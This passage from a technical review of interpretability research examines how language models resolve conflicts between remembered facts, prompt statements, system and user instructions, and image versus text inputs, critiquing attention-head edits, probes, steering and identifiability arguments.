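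L15H7 is also specialised, and many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same edit to CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the model gave both the stated and the remembered answers less often and gave more invalid ones. The head seems to supply geographical knowledge, with no sign that it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

### Problems with the prompts

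The original study required the true answer to be the model's first choice when the prompt contained no false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues checked the iPhone-style prompts and found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met this condition, compared with 9,137 of the Pythia prompts. In the other GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was a weak competitor even before the false statement was added.

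The main result holds without this mistake. The researchers collected 6,098 prompts that met the condition and on which GPT-2 Small gave one of the two answers. On these prompts, multiplying the two weights by 5 raised the share of remembered answers from 5% to 46%, almost as large an increase as in the original study.

A second, more serious problem is that the subject often contains the true answer, as with products such as the "Nintendo DS Lite". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. Both competing words are then in the prompt, and the model can copy "Nintendo" without using any stored fact about the company. The iPhone example differs from most of the prompts it is supposed to represent, because its subject doesn't contain the answer.

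The table shows GPT-2's answers when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the two weights by 10, which in their tests worked slightly better than 5.

| Prompts | Number | True answer | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject contains the true answer | 6,229 | 71% | Not given |
| Subject doesn't contain it | 3,771 | 23% | 45% |

When GPT-2 had to rely on memory, the edit led to a third answer, neither the stated one nor the true one, about twice as often as it led to the true answer. The edit usually suppressed the stated answer, but this was often not enough to make the model produce the true one.

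The original selection rule probably made this problem worse. GPT-2 Small stores few facts, so selecting sentences it completes correctly favours those that contain the answer. Pythia-6.9B stores more, and only 2,855 of its prompts had the answer in the subject. In the remaining 7,145, the edit raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

The repeated answers may also explain another of the original findings. Using the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues found the remembered answer at the subject's position in GPT-2's early layers. Dotsinski and colleagues saw the same pattern in prompts about cars, whose names often include the manufacturer, but not in prompts about arts and entertainment. The lens may have detected "Honda", for example, only because the prompt contained the words "Honda Aviator".

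Cars and computers made up more than half of the GPT-2 prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues tested the edit separately for each topic, the true answer won most of the time for these two topics and for internet and telecommunications. For all other topics, the stated answer still won more often.

### Whether the heads respond to falsehood

L10H7 and L11H10 might suppress "Google" because it contradicts the fact the model learned in training, or because the model is about to repeat a word from the prompt. The second explanation is how copy suppression works in L10H7.

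Campregher and colleagues separated these explanations by making the statement true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have no effect here. But with a multiplier of 10, both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

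In GPT-2 Small, making the same edit to randomly chosen heads in the same layers rarely changed the answer at multipliers up to 10, so the effect depends on these particular heads. The evidence favours general copy suppression.

The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker form of the first explanation, in which the heads suppress every copied word but suppress false ones more strongly. Testing this would require comparing what the unedited heads write after true and false statements, using prompts in which the model is equally close to copying the word.

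### How much the wording matters

If the model mainly repeats a sentence it has just read, rewording the second sentence should make copying less likely. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "iPhone was developed by" with the question "What company developed iPhone?" and kept the false statement. GPT-2 Small then gave the remembered answer in 49.8% of cases, up from 5% with the original wording, which is about the same effect as editing the two heads.

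The two percentages come from different sets of prompts, so some of the difference may come from how the prompts were selected. For the question version, the researchers kept 4,329 prompts, all of which the model answered correctly without the false statement. They also excluded any prompt on which it gave neither answer.

They then added the edit to the question version and reported 94% remembered answers. That figure also leaves out all other answers, which had become common:

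| Question version | Remembered | Stated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| After the edit | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Remembered answers rose from 50% to 64% of all 4,329 prompts. The model no longer gave the stated answer on 1,996 prompts, but it switched to the remembered answer on only 593 of them and gave different words on the other 1,403.

This reproduction usually calls the edit an "ablation", although multiplying a weight by 5 strengthens a head. One passage also describes L10H7 and L11H10 as the main heads favouring the stated answer, but they are actually the main heads opposing it.

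Smaller changes in wording also matter. Campregher and colleagues tried different sentence patterns, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." Without any edit to the model, GPT-2 Small gave the remembered answer 0.1% to 4.1% of the time when both sentences had the same pattern, and 2.6% to 21.9% of the time when the patterns differed. Changing the first word of the prompt had less effect. Dotsinski and colleagues got remembered answers 1.9% of the time with "Review" and 6.4% with "Assess".

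Repeating the statement has the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when the false capital appeared twice before the question, every Pythia model they tested chose it over the true one in 85% to 97% of cases.

The edit also worked poorly in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head, L27H20, with a large direct effect in favour of the stated answer. They tried switching it off and multiplying by 5 the weights of the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer. These edits raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. The competition may involve more heads in Llama, or the important heads may act through later layers, an effect that direct logit attribution can't detect.

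### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the competition with memory heads, which retrieve the remembered answer, and context heads, which copy the stated one. They asked the model for capitals it could name correctly on its own, but added a false statement to the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome".

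One experiment stopped the last position of GPT-2 XL from attending to different parts of the prompt, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. When the model had answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more likely. Blocking attention to "France" in the same false statement made "Paris" less likely, because the model partly retrieves the remembered capital from the country's name. A single statement can therefore support both answers, so the total attention it receives doesn't show which answer that attention helps.

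When the prompt also contained the true statement, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it mostly copied "Paris" from the prompt and no longer retrieved it from "France". An experiment with two contradictory statements may therefore not test memory at all, even if one of the statements is a fact the model knows.

Jin and colleagues next used path patching to find the heads that supported the unwanted answer, and removed them. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of stated capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. Both effects appeared in several model families.

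The division into two groups holds up less well when the conflict takes another form. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compares a single false sentence with a fluent paragraph that supports the same false answer. Li, Chen and Tong removed individual heads from Google's Gemma-2b by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the change in each answer's probability. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the stated answer's probability in the one-sentence version.

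| Head removed | Stated answer, sentence | Remembered answer, sentence | Stated answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With the single sentence, all four heads work against the stated answer. With the paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 support it. (The paper calls these four "context heads". This is roughly the opposite of how Jin and colleagues use the term, because removing one of their context heads makes the stated answer less likely.)

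Li and colleagues conclude that a head can help produce both remembered answers and answers from the context, depending on what earlier layers pass to it. Part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation, because damaging almost any part of a model tends to make its leading answer less likely. Also, in one of their tests, the remembered answer started with a probability of only 0.03 when the prompt included a paragraph, so it could rise a lot but hardly fall.

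Results for whole layers fit this explanation. Removing nearly any attention or feedforward block lowered the remembered answer's probability when there was no false statement, and raised it when there was a false paragraph. A reversal this uniform could come more from the starting probabilities than from a change in what each block does. Measuring the logit difference, and replacing head outputs with averages instead of zeros, would help show how much of the role switching is real.

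Edits that work individually can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues ranked components by how much removing each one helped the model give the remembered answer despite a false paragraph in the prompt. Removing the top-ranked component raised the remembered answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently than they did in the individual tests.

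The researchers designed their own method around this problem. They select heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict, run the model once, and save those heads' outputs. They then run the model again and add scaled copies of the saved outputs, so the edit to one head doesn't alter the signal added for another. They report that this could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the stated answer, even when the contradicting statement was a paragraph long. Some heads must therefore have a fairly stable effect, but this is weak evidence about typical heads because the method selects the stable ones.

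### Copying against recall in 2026

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for a signal that switches a model between copying and recall. They compared false claims about a subject, for example that a ridge in Antarctica lies in the Americas, with unrelated sentences about gardening that contain the same false answer. They subtracted the average activation for the false claims from the average for the unrelated sentences to get a steering vector, a direction that can be added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

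Subtracting 3 times this vector was enough to push models towards copying, and the edit worked at the subject, at the false answer or at the last position. Pushing them towards recall required adding 30 times the vector, which worked only at the false answer and made the models' text noticeably less fluent. At that position, adding the vector reduced attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject. This resembles the iPhone experiments, in which the remembered answer also won only because the stated one lost influence.

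In Gemma 2 2B, on questions from the PopQA dataset, the recall edit produced the true answer in up to 66% of cases, while the copying edit produced the stated answer in at most 34%. The paper's title says that copying is easier to induce, but "easier" refers to the size and position of the edit, not its success rate.

The two experiments also used different contexts, since the copying test started from vague text that the model normally ignored. Every model had instructions to copy an answer from the text whenever one was present, which could by itself make recall harder to induce. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have influenced the result. Their three models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and both edits were much weaker in the smallest.

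Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city study on 31 models, and their results suggest that a model's preference for memory or context isn't fixed. Larger models relied more on memory overall, but post-training changed the balance in different directions. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

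Replacing the false sentence with a supporting paragraph increased the share of stated answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. This makes it harder to compare heads between the two types of conflict, because the model starts closer to the stated answer when the prompt contains the paragraph.

### What a repeat of the study should do differently

A repeat of the study could keep the iPhone prompt but would need a better set of facts around it. The researcher should test the model on each fact without the false statement, in every wording the study uses, and drop any fact that the model gets wrong or whose subject contains the answer. GPT-2 Small may not get enough of the remaining facts right, in which case a larger model would be better. No topic should dominate, and every wording should use the same facts, so that a difference in results between the question and the repeated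 sentence can't come from the choice of facts.

The prompts should also distinguish between the explanations of what the suppressing heads do. The table gives the predicted effect of strengthening these heads under each explanation. "Veltra" is an invented product, so the model can't have stored a fact about who developed it.

| Statement before the sentence to complete | If heads suppress any copied word | If heads suppress only false statements |
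|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. | "Google" falls | "Google" falls |
| iPhone was developed by Apple. | "Apple" falls | No change |
| Veltra was developed by Google. | "Google" falls | No change |

The second row repeats the test by Campregher and colleagues. In the third row, the model copies "Google", as in the first, but has no remembered answer that contradicts it. If the model is equally close to copying "Google" in both rows but the heads lower it more in the first, the heads may be responding partly to the contradiction.

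Results should cover all prompts, including those with other answers. The logit difference alone isn't enough for this question, because it shifts toward "Apple" whether an edit strengthens "Apple" or only weakens "Google". Reporting how each of the two logits changes relative to the average logit would show which happened.

The usual checks with separate test facts and random heads apply here, and the test facts should include new topics. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, where direct logit attribution found few strong heads, path patching could reveal heads that affect the output through later heads.

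Finally, the edits should keep the two heads' attention within its normal range. For example, if their attention to the stated answer varies from 0.3 to 0.6 across unedited prompts, adjusting the scores before the softmax to vary attention within that range would show how much these heads normally contribute to the choice between "Google" and "Apple".

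## Following the competition from layer to layer

The iPhone experiments identified heads that can change an answer, but a competition usually runs through many layers. "Google" might pull ahead in layer 7, fall behind in layer 10 and still win. To find the layer where one input wins, researchers measure which input is ahead after each layer, or cut off one input at different layers and check at which layers this changes the answer.

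### Four ways to measure depth

The simplest measurement is the logit difference after each layer, read with the logit lens. The most useful number is the last layer at which the difference changes sign, because the eventual winner stays ahead after that. This layer should be found separately for each prompt, because an average across prompts can hide it. Suppose "red" overtakes "blue" at layer 10 in half of the prompts and at layer 30 in the other half, and the lead is always 2. Between layers 10 and 30, the average difference is 0, which looks like a tie even though one answer leads by 2 in every prompt.

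A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict the outcome from the residual stream vector at one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and predicts "red" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A probe can work in layers where the logit lens fails, since the information doesn't have to resemble a token yet. But its success shows only that the vector contains enough information to predict the outcome, and later layers may not use that information.

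A subspace readout gives each answer its own set of directions and compares how strongly the residual stream points along each set. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the unembedding vectors of up to ten words per answer, including Chinese words because the middle layers of its models often decode into Chinese. An answer's score is the highest logit among its words. This detects an answer before the model has selected a wording, but it favours the answer with the longer word list. If the logits were pure noise, the highest of ten would exceed the highest of three by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, so the lists should be equally long.

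Masking changes the model's computation. The researcher stops certain positions from attending to one input in some of the layers and checks whether the answer changes. The mask can cover all layers up to layer $k$, all layers from $k$ onward, or a short window. Suppose the answer position can read "red" only in layers 10 and 14:

| Masked layers | If reading "red" once is enough | If the model needs both readings |
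|---|---|---|
| 0 to $k$ | The answer changes when $k$ is 14 or more | The answer changes when $k$ is 10 or more |
| $k$ to the last layer | The answer changes when $k$ is 10 or less | The answer changes when $k$ is 14 or less |
| A window of three layers | The answer never changes | The answer changes if the window includes 10 or 14 |

A short window can therefore miss an input that the model reads twice. All three masks also miss indirect routes. If an earlier layer has copied "red" to another token, the answer position can still get it from that token.

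### Predicting whether the system or the user wins

Chat models receive a system message from the developer and messages from the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and one to answer in markdown. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction the answer followed.

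All eight models followed more than 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. In a conflict, they followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, with Llama-3.1-8B the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a control where both were in the user's message, so the system message seems to weaken an instruction in this model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite effect, following the system instruction 20 points more often.

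The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, at the last token of the prompt. They used equal numbers of system-following and user-following cases, so guessing would score 0.5. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within each outcome.

| Probe | Direction | Best layer | Accuracy |
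|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | Fitted to the outcomes | 20 | 0.92 |
| Covariance-corrected difference | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ | 26 | 0.97 |

One figure caption places the 0.97 at layer 12, the layer the researchers used for steering. The best layer ranges from 44% to 81% of the model's depth depending on the probe, so the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is a poor estimate of where the model decides.

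Probes trained on shuffled outcomes scored 0.49 to 0.50, so the 0.97 isn't due to chance. A more demanding baseline predicted the outcome without activations, using only the pair of instructions in the prompt, which one was in the system message and how each message was worded. It scored 0.80, since some instructions win far more often than others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the activations add 17 points.

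That gap is probably too large, because the baseline adds separate weights for the pair and for the order, and some simple preferences don't fit such a sum. For example, a model might always prefer JSON to plain text and numbered lists to bullets, wherever the instructions are. Pair and order together predict every outcome. But suppose JSON and bullets are listed first in their pairs. When the first instruction is in the system message, the system message wins with JSON and loses with bullets, and swapping the order reverses both results. No sum of separate weights gets all four cases right. A baseline with one weight for each combination of pair and order would be fairer.

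Results from two other models also suggest that the probes rely partly on the particular instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on one category of instructions and tested on another scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 within a category. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.56 and 0.65. Probes also stayed accurate when the researchers trained and tested them at the end of the system message. The model hasn't read the user's instruction at that point, so these probes can only have used the content of the system message, not the outcome of a conflict.

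The highest accuracies in these two models were 0.95 and 0.93, but both were measured after the model had started answering. The Qwen figure comes from the last generated token, where a probe can detect whether the model has just written JSON.

### Why the most accurate probe steered badly

To test whether the probe directions affect the outcome, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added them to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 while the model answered. They used four pairs of instructions in both orders and collected 96 answers for each of the eight combinations. They counted only coherent answers, because under one setting the model appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

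Without steering, the model followed the system message in 13.2% of cases. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each pair of instructions, raised this to 53.0%. Steering with the covariance-corrected direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised it only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

An invented example with only two numbers in the residual stream shows how this can happen. Later layers use only the first number to choose an answer.

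| | Gap between the two outcomes' averages | Standard deviation within each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 4 |
| Second number | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second number has a smaller gap but is much less noisy, so it predicts the outcome better. The difference in means is (4, 0.2), and a probe along it is right 69% of the time if the noise is Gaussian. Dividing each gap by its variance gives the covariance-corrected direction, (0.25, 20), which is right 87% of the time. But adding a vector of length 4 along this direction raises the first number by only 0.05, which barely affects the answer. It also moves the second number by 40 standard deviations, which could easily disrupt a real model. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.06 in this example, and the corresponding directions in Llama-3.1-8B had an average similarity of 0.02.

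The rise to 53.0% shows that steering with the averaged direction can change the outcome, but not that the direction represents "follow the system". When the system message asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, steering made the model follow the system in 85% of cases. When the system message asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text, system compliance stayed near zero. It also stayed near zero in one of the two orders for verb tense. For these instructions, the direction may simply push the model towards plain text or a particular tense. The results for list formats and opening words support the researchers' interpretation better, because steering raised system compliance above 65% in both orders. The tense results are less reliable because the checking program counted some future-tense answers as present tense.

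### Tracing the answer back to two instructions

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from the first token of the answer. In one example, the model is about to break its system instruction and begin its answer with the French word "Je". The last position of the prompt attends more to the user's instruction than to the system's, especially in later layers. The researchers call this case representative, but it is a single prompt.

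They then use direct logit attribution to calculate how much each instruction contributes to the next token through each head. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, they enlarge the system instruction's value vectors and shrink the user's. Scaling a position's value vector has the same effect as multiplying its attention weight after the softmax. The table shows how often the model followed the system instruction in one set of prompts, both with this method and when the system message instead included "You must always follow this constraint."

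| Model | Unedited | Added sentence | Edited values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

The edit also works on conflicts within the user's message. In one test, the message contained two conflicting instructions, one attributed to a senior person, such as a chief executive, and the other to a junior person, such as an intern. In Llama-3.1-8B, weakening the senior person's instruction and strengthening the junior person's lowered the share of answers that followed the senior person from 42.1% to 14.9%.

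These effects are large, but the attribution doesn't show why the user's instruction was winning. It measures contributions to the token the model is about to write. If the model is about to obey the user, that token begins the answer the user asked for, so the user's instruction will usually get more of the credit. Measuring contributions to the logit difference between the two possible first tokens would avoid this.

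Zeng and colleagues edit the value vectors after the model has processed the prompt, so the edit changes only the information that the answer's tokens draw from the instructions. The user's instruction may have more influence by then, but changing this information while the model answers can still reverse the outcome.

### Image against text

A vision-language model turns an image into vectors and places them in the same sequence as the text tokens. Zhang and colleagues built 2,000 cases in which an image and a passage support different answers, and an instruction specifies which source to follow. They masked attention in three-layer windows of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

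Stopping the instruction tokens from attending to the image or passage made the model much less likely to give the requested answer, while stopping the generated tokens from attending to it directly made little difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the critical layers were 14 to 16 out of 28. The instruction's position just before the answer doesn't seem to explain the effect, because masking attention from a nearby formatting instruction had little effect, even after the researchers swapped the two instructions.

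They repeated the test with image captions and a misleading passage. METEOR, a score for similarity to human captions, was 20.0 without masking. It stayed at 20.0 when the generated tokens could not attend to the image in layers 14 to 16, but fell to 2.3 when the instruction tokens could not. A drop this large may mean that the captions became unusable, not just that they followed the passage instead of the image.

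Zhang and colleagues then applied their subspace readout to the instruction tokens. When the model followed the instruction, the readout favoured the eventual answer about half the time (chance level) in shallow layers and more than 95% of the time in deep ones. Shallow attention layers raised the scores of both answers about equally, while deep ones raised the requested answer's score more. The researchers conclude that shallow layers pass on both inputs and deep layers select between them.

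Attention also pushed towards the requested answer when the model gave the other one, so attention selecting the wrong input can't by itself explain these failures. The feedforward blocks had no such consistent effect.

Setting the outputs of the 40 most important heads (about 5% of all heads) to zero at the instruction tokens reduced correct use of the passage by around 60 percentage points. Removing random heads had little effect. The selected heads also seem fairly specialised, since removing 30 of them lowered the model's MMLU score for general knowledge only from 68.3 to 66.9.

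Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, searched for such heads by patching. They ran each prompt with both inputs, with only the image and with only the text. They then inserted each head's output from the two single-input runs into the run with both, at the last position of the prompt. A head scored highly only if its image-only output favoured the image's answer and its text-only output favoured the text's answer. In each of four models, they used 10 prompts to choose 30 heads, then shifted those heads' attention scores towards one input. The table shows the results of shifting Qwen3-VL-8B towards the image.

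| Edited heads | Image's answer | Text's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 42.20% |
| 30 random heads | 47.50% | 42.30% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones | 54.75% | 34.90% |
| 30 selected heads | 79.50% | 5.25% |
| All heads | 77.10% | 6.10% |

In the third row, random heads from the right layers produced less than a quarter of the effect of the selected heads, so the outcome seems to depend more on the particular heads than on their layers.

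The edit is extreme, though. For the strongest head, it adds 30 to the scores of image tokens and subtracts 30 from those of text tokens, which leaves almost none of that head's attention on the text. The researchers chose the heads by their effect at the last position but applied the edit at every position, so it doesn't show at which positions the heads matter.

Image quality also affects the outcome. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given only the image, strong blurring lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 65.1%. When it was also given a conflicting text, blurring lowered the share of answers that followed the image from 47.25% to 3.2%. Results for clear images may therefore not hold for images that are hard to recognise.

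### Image against memory

In two other studies, at least one of the competing answers comes from the model's training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach of the iPhone study to odd images, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B completed "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" 78% of the time. With the image, "sun" had a probability of 26% and "moon" 17%.

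Across 436 such prompts, the attention blocks mostly favoured the image's answer and the feedforward blocks the remembered one. The attention blocks' effect grew from about layer 15 of 32 and peaked in the last four layers. Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most favoured each answer. Those favouring the image's answer gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those favouring the remembered answer.

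Strengthening the memory heads' attention to text and weakening the image heads' attention to the image raised the share of remembered answers from 27% to 74%. In Gemma-3-12B, the share rose to 83% from either 24% or 18% (the paper reports both figures). The same edit to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the image heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on an object recognition test, so these heads aren't needed for ordinary vision.

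*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) compares questions that name an entity with questions that show it in an image. Each question followed a false claim about the entity, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered for 2% of buildings when the question named them and 83% when it showed them in an image. The gap was much smaller for most other facts, and Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap for countries.

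To find out when the false claim takes effect, the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to it in layers 0 to $k$. For named entities, this made the remembered answer much more likely, and the effect was usually largest around the middle layers. The entity's tokens could still attend to the claim in later layers, but this didn't make up for the missing early attention.

When the researchers then repeated the masking but restored the feedforward outputs from the normal run, most of the change disappeared. Early attention to the false claim therefore seems to work mainly by suppressing the feedforward blocks that would otherwise retrieve the remembered fact. The mask had little effect for entities in images, because the claim had hardly suppressed these blocks.

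Paraselli and colleagues suspected that the model recognises an image too late for suppression to work. They copied the image's activations from a later layer into the first, so the model had more layers to process an image it had already recognised. The share of remembered answers fell almost to the level for named entities. This supports their explanation, though the share would also fall if the model gave unrelated answers.

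Changing the prompts had a similar effect. When the false claim referred to a picture of the entity instead of its name, the models gave the remembered answer more often to questions that named the entity. When the claim and the question used the same picture, the models gave the remembered answer less often than in the original test with a written claim. This drop was smaller with two different pictures of the same entity. The claim apparently has to match the question in the early layers to suppress the remembered fact.

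### Comparing depths

The table shows each layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. The studies may number layers from 0 or from 1, which changes a fraction by at most 0.04.

| Model and conflict | Measurement | Layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, text claim against memory | Removing feedforward blocks at an image of the entity has the most effect | 9–14 of 34 | 0.26–0.41 |
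| Llama-3.1-8B, system against user | Adding a direction changes the outcome | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, system against user | Three probes reach their highest accuracy | 14, 20 and 26 of 32 | 0.44, 0.63 and 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image against text | Masking attention from the instruction has the most effect | 14–16 of 28 | 0.50–0.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b, system against user | Best probe, at the first generated token | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |
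| Qwen2.5-7B, system against user | Best probe, at the last generated token | 19 of 28 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, image against memory | Attention's direct effect starts to grow | 15 of 32 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, image against memory | Attention's direct effect is largest | 29–32 of 32 | 0.91–1.00 |

The interventions that test particular layers all fall at relative depths between 0.26 and 0.57, while the readings extend from 0.44 to the last layer. This pattern is only rough because the rows mix several models and kinds of conflict, and nobody has shown that layer 12 is the best place to steer Llama-3.1-8B. But the depth at which a competition appears to end clearly depends on how one measures it.

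### Do early layers carry and late layers decide?

The strongest evidence for the common claim that the competition is decided in late layers comes from Zhang et al. and Ortu et al. In both studies, the outcome becomes visible in late layers, and editing a few selected heads changes it. However, the measurements would make the decision look late even in a model where no particular layer decides the outcome.

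Researchers often sort prompts by their final answer and ask how early the readout agrees with it. At the answer position, agreement must reach 100% at the last layer, because the readout there is the model's output. Imagine a model in which every layer adds an independent random amount to the logit difference, so that no layer decides. At a fraction $t$ of the depth, the current leader is the eventual winner with probability

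$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{V(t)}{V(1)}} ,$$

where $V(t)$ is the variance added up to that point. The table shows the result if all layers add amounts of the same typical size, and if this size doubles with each quarter of the depth.

| Depth | Same size throughout | Size doubles each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 67% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

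The only difference in the last column is that later layers write more, which makes it look like a late decision. A sharp rise well before the end is better evidence of a decision. When every layer writes the same amount, agreement passes 95% only in the last 3% of the depth, so a readout that reaches 95% at three quarters of the depth would show that something happened earlier.

The logit lens adds to the problem because it often can't read early layers. A readout at chance level could mean that neither input dominates yet, or that one does in a form the lens can't detect. This weakens the evidence that shallow layers treat both inputs equally.

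Direct attribution is also biased towards late layers, because it misses early heads that work by changing where later heads attend. In GPT-2 Small's two-name task, it would have identified the name movers in layers 9 and 10 but missed the heads in layers 7 and 8 that redirect their attention. Patching at the last position avoids this error because it includes effects through later heads, but it misses anything an early head does at other positions.

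Some results contradict the claim. Paraselli and colleagues found that early attention to a false claim about a named entity affects which fact the model retrieves, and that later attention can't replace it. The early layers therefore do more than carry both inputs forward. This evidence comes from conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, so it may not apply when both answers are in the prompt. The masking results of Zhang and colleagues also point to the middle of the network, where the instruction tokens collect information from the image and text. They don't show whether the model chooses between them there or only gathers information for a later choice.

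For the prompts about Anna's key, patching could help locate the choice without the logit lens. The donor would again be the same prompt with "label" and "note" swapped. The researcher would replace the residual stream after each layer in turn, patching the two statements and the last position in separate runs. If patching the last position closes 5% of the gap in logit difference after layer 10 and 80% after layer 18, most of the information that determines the outcome must have reached that position between those layers. If patching only the colour words closes most of the gap after layer 10, the model had by then marked the words in a way that favours one of them, long before the logit lens would show which colour wins at the last position.

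## Whether one set of measurements has only one explanation

Two researchers could study the same prompts about Anna's key and find different heads that determine whether the model outputs "red" or "blue". One of them may have made a mistake, but both explanations may also fit all the measurements. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if no conflicting explanation meets the same criteria.

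### What the attention weights determine

As the softmax formula shows, attention weights depend only on the differences between a head's scores. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, recover the scores from the weights as

$$s_j = \log a_j + c ,$$

where $c$ can be any number, as long as it is the same for every source position.

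Queries and keys leave more room. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(Mq)\cdot(M^{-\top}k) = q\cdot k ,$$

so a model could transform all of a head's queries and keys in this way without changing a single score. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a product of 5. Doubling the query's first entry and halving the key's first entry gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and their product is also 5. Only the combined matrix $W_{QK}$ affects the scores, so the individual entries of a query or key have no meaning of their own. The same is true of the value and output matrices, where only the product matters.

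This affects some common measurements. In the example, the cosine similarity between query and key rises from 0.71 to 0.98, although the head behaves exactly as before. These transformations can change the size of a cosine similarity but not its sign. Luger and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and an equivalent model could have given a value closer to 0 or to −1. Rotary embeddings allow fewer of these transformations, because the scores must stay the same at every distance between the two tokens.

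### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head can read three tokens: "red", "blue" and a later word to which an earlier layer has copied half of each colour. Their value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the head attends equally to the two colours, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), it writes (0.5, 0.5). If it attends only to the later word, with weights (0, 0, 1), it writes the same vector. A softmax can't produce weights of exactly 0, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) also give (0.5, 0.5).

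Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is unavoidable in long texts. With $n$ inputs and values of dimension $d_v$, the number of independent ways to change the weights without changing the output is at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

whenever this number is positive. The 1 is there because the weights must still sum to 1. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. A head with 128-dimensional values and a prompt of 4,000 tokens leaves at least 3,871 such directions. The three-token example has none by this formula, and works only because the third value lies exactly halfway between the other two.

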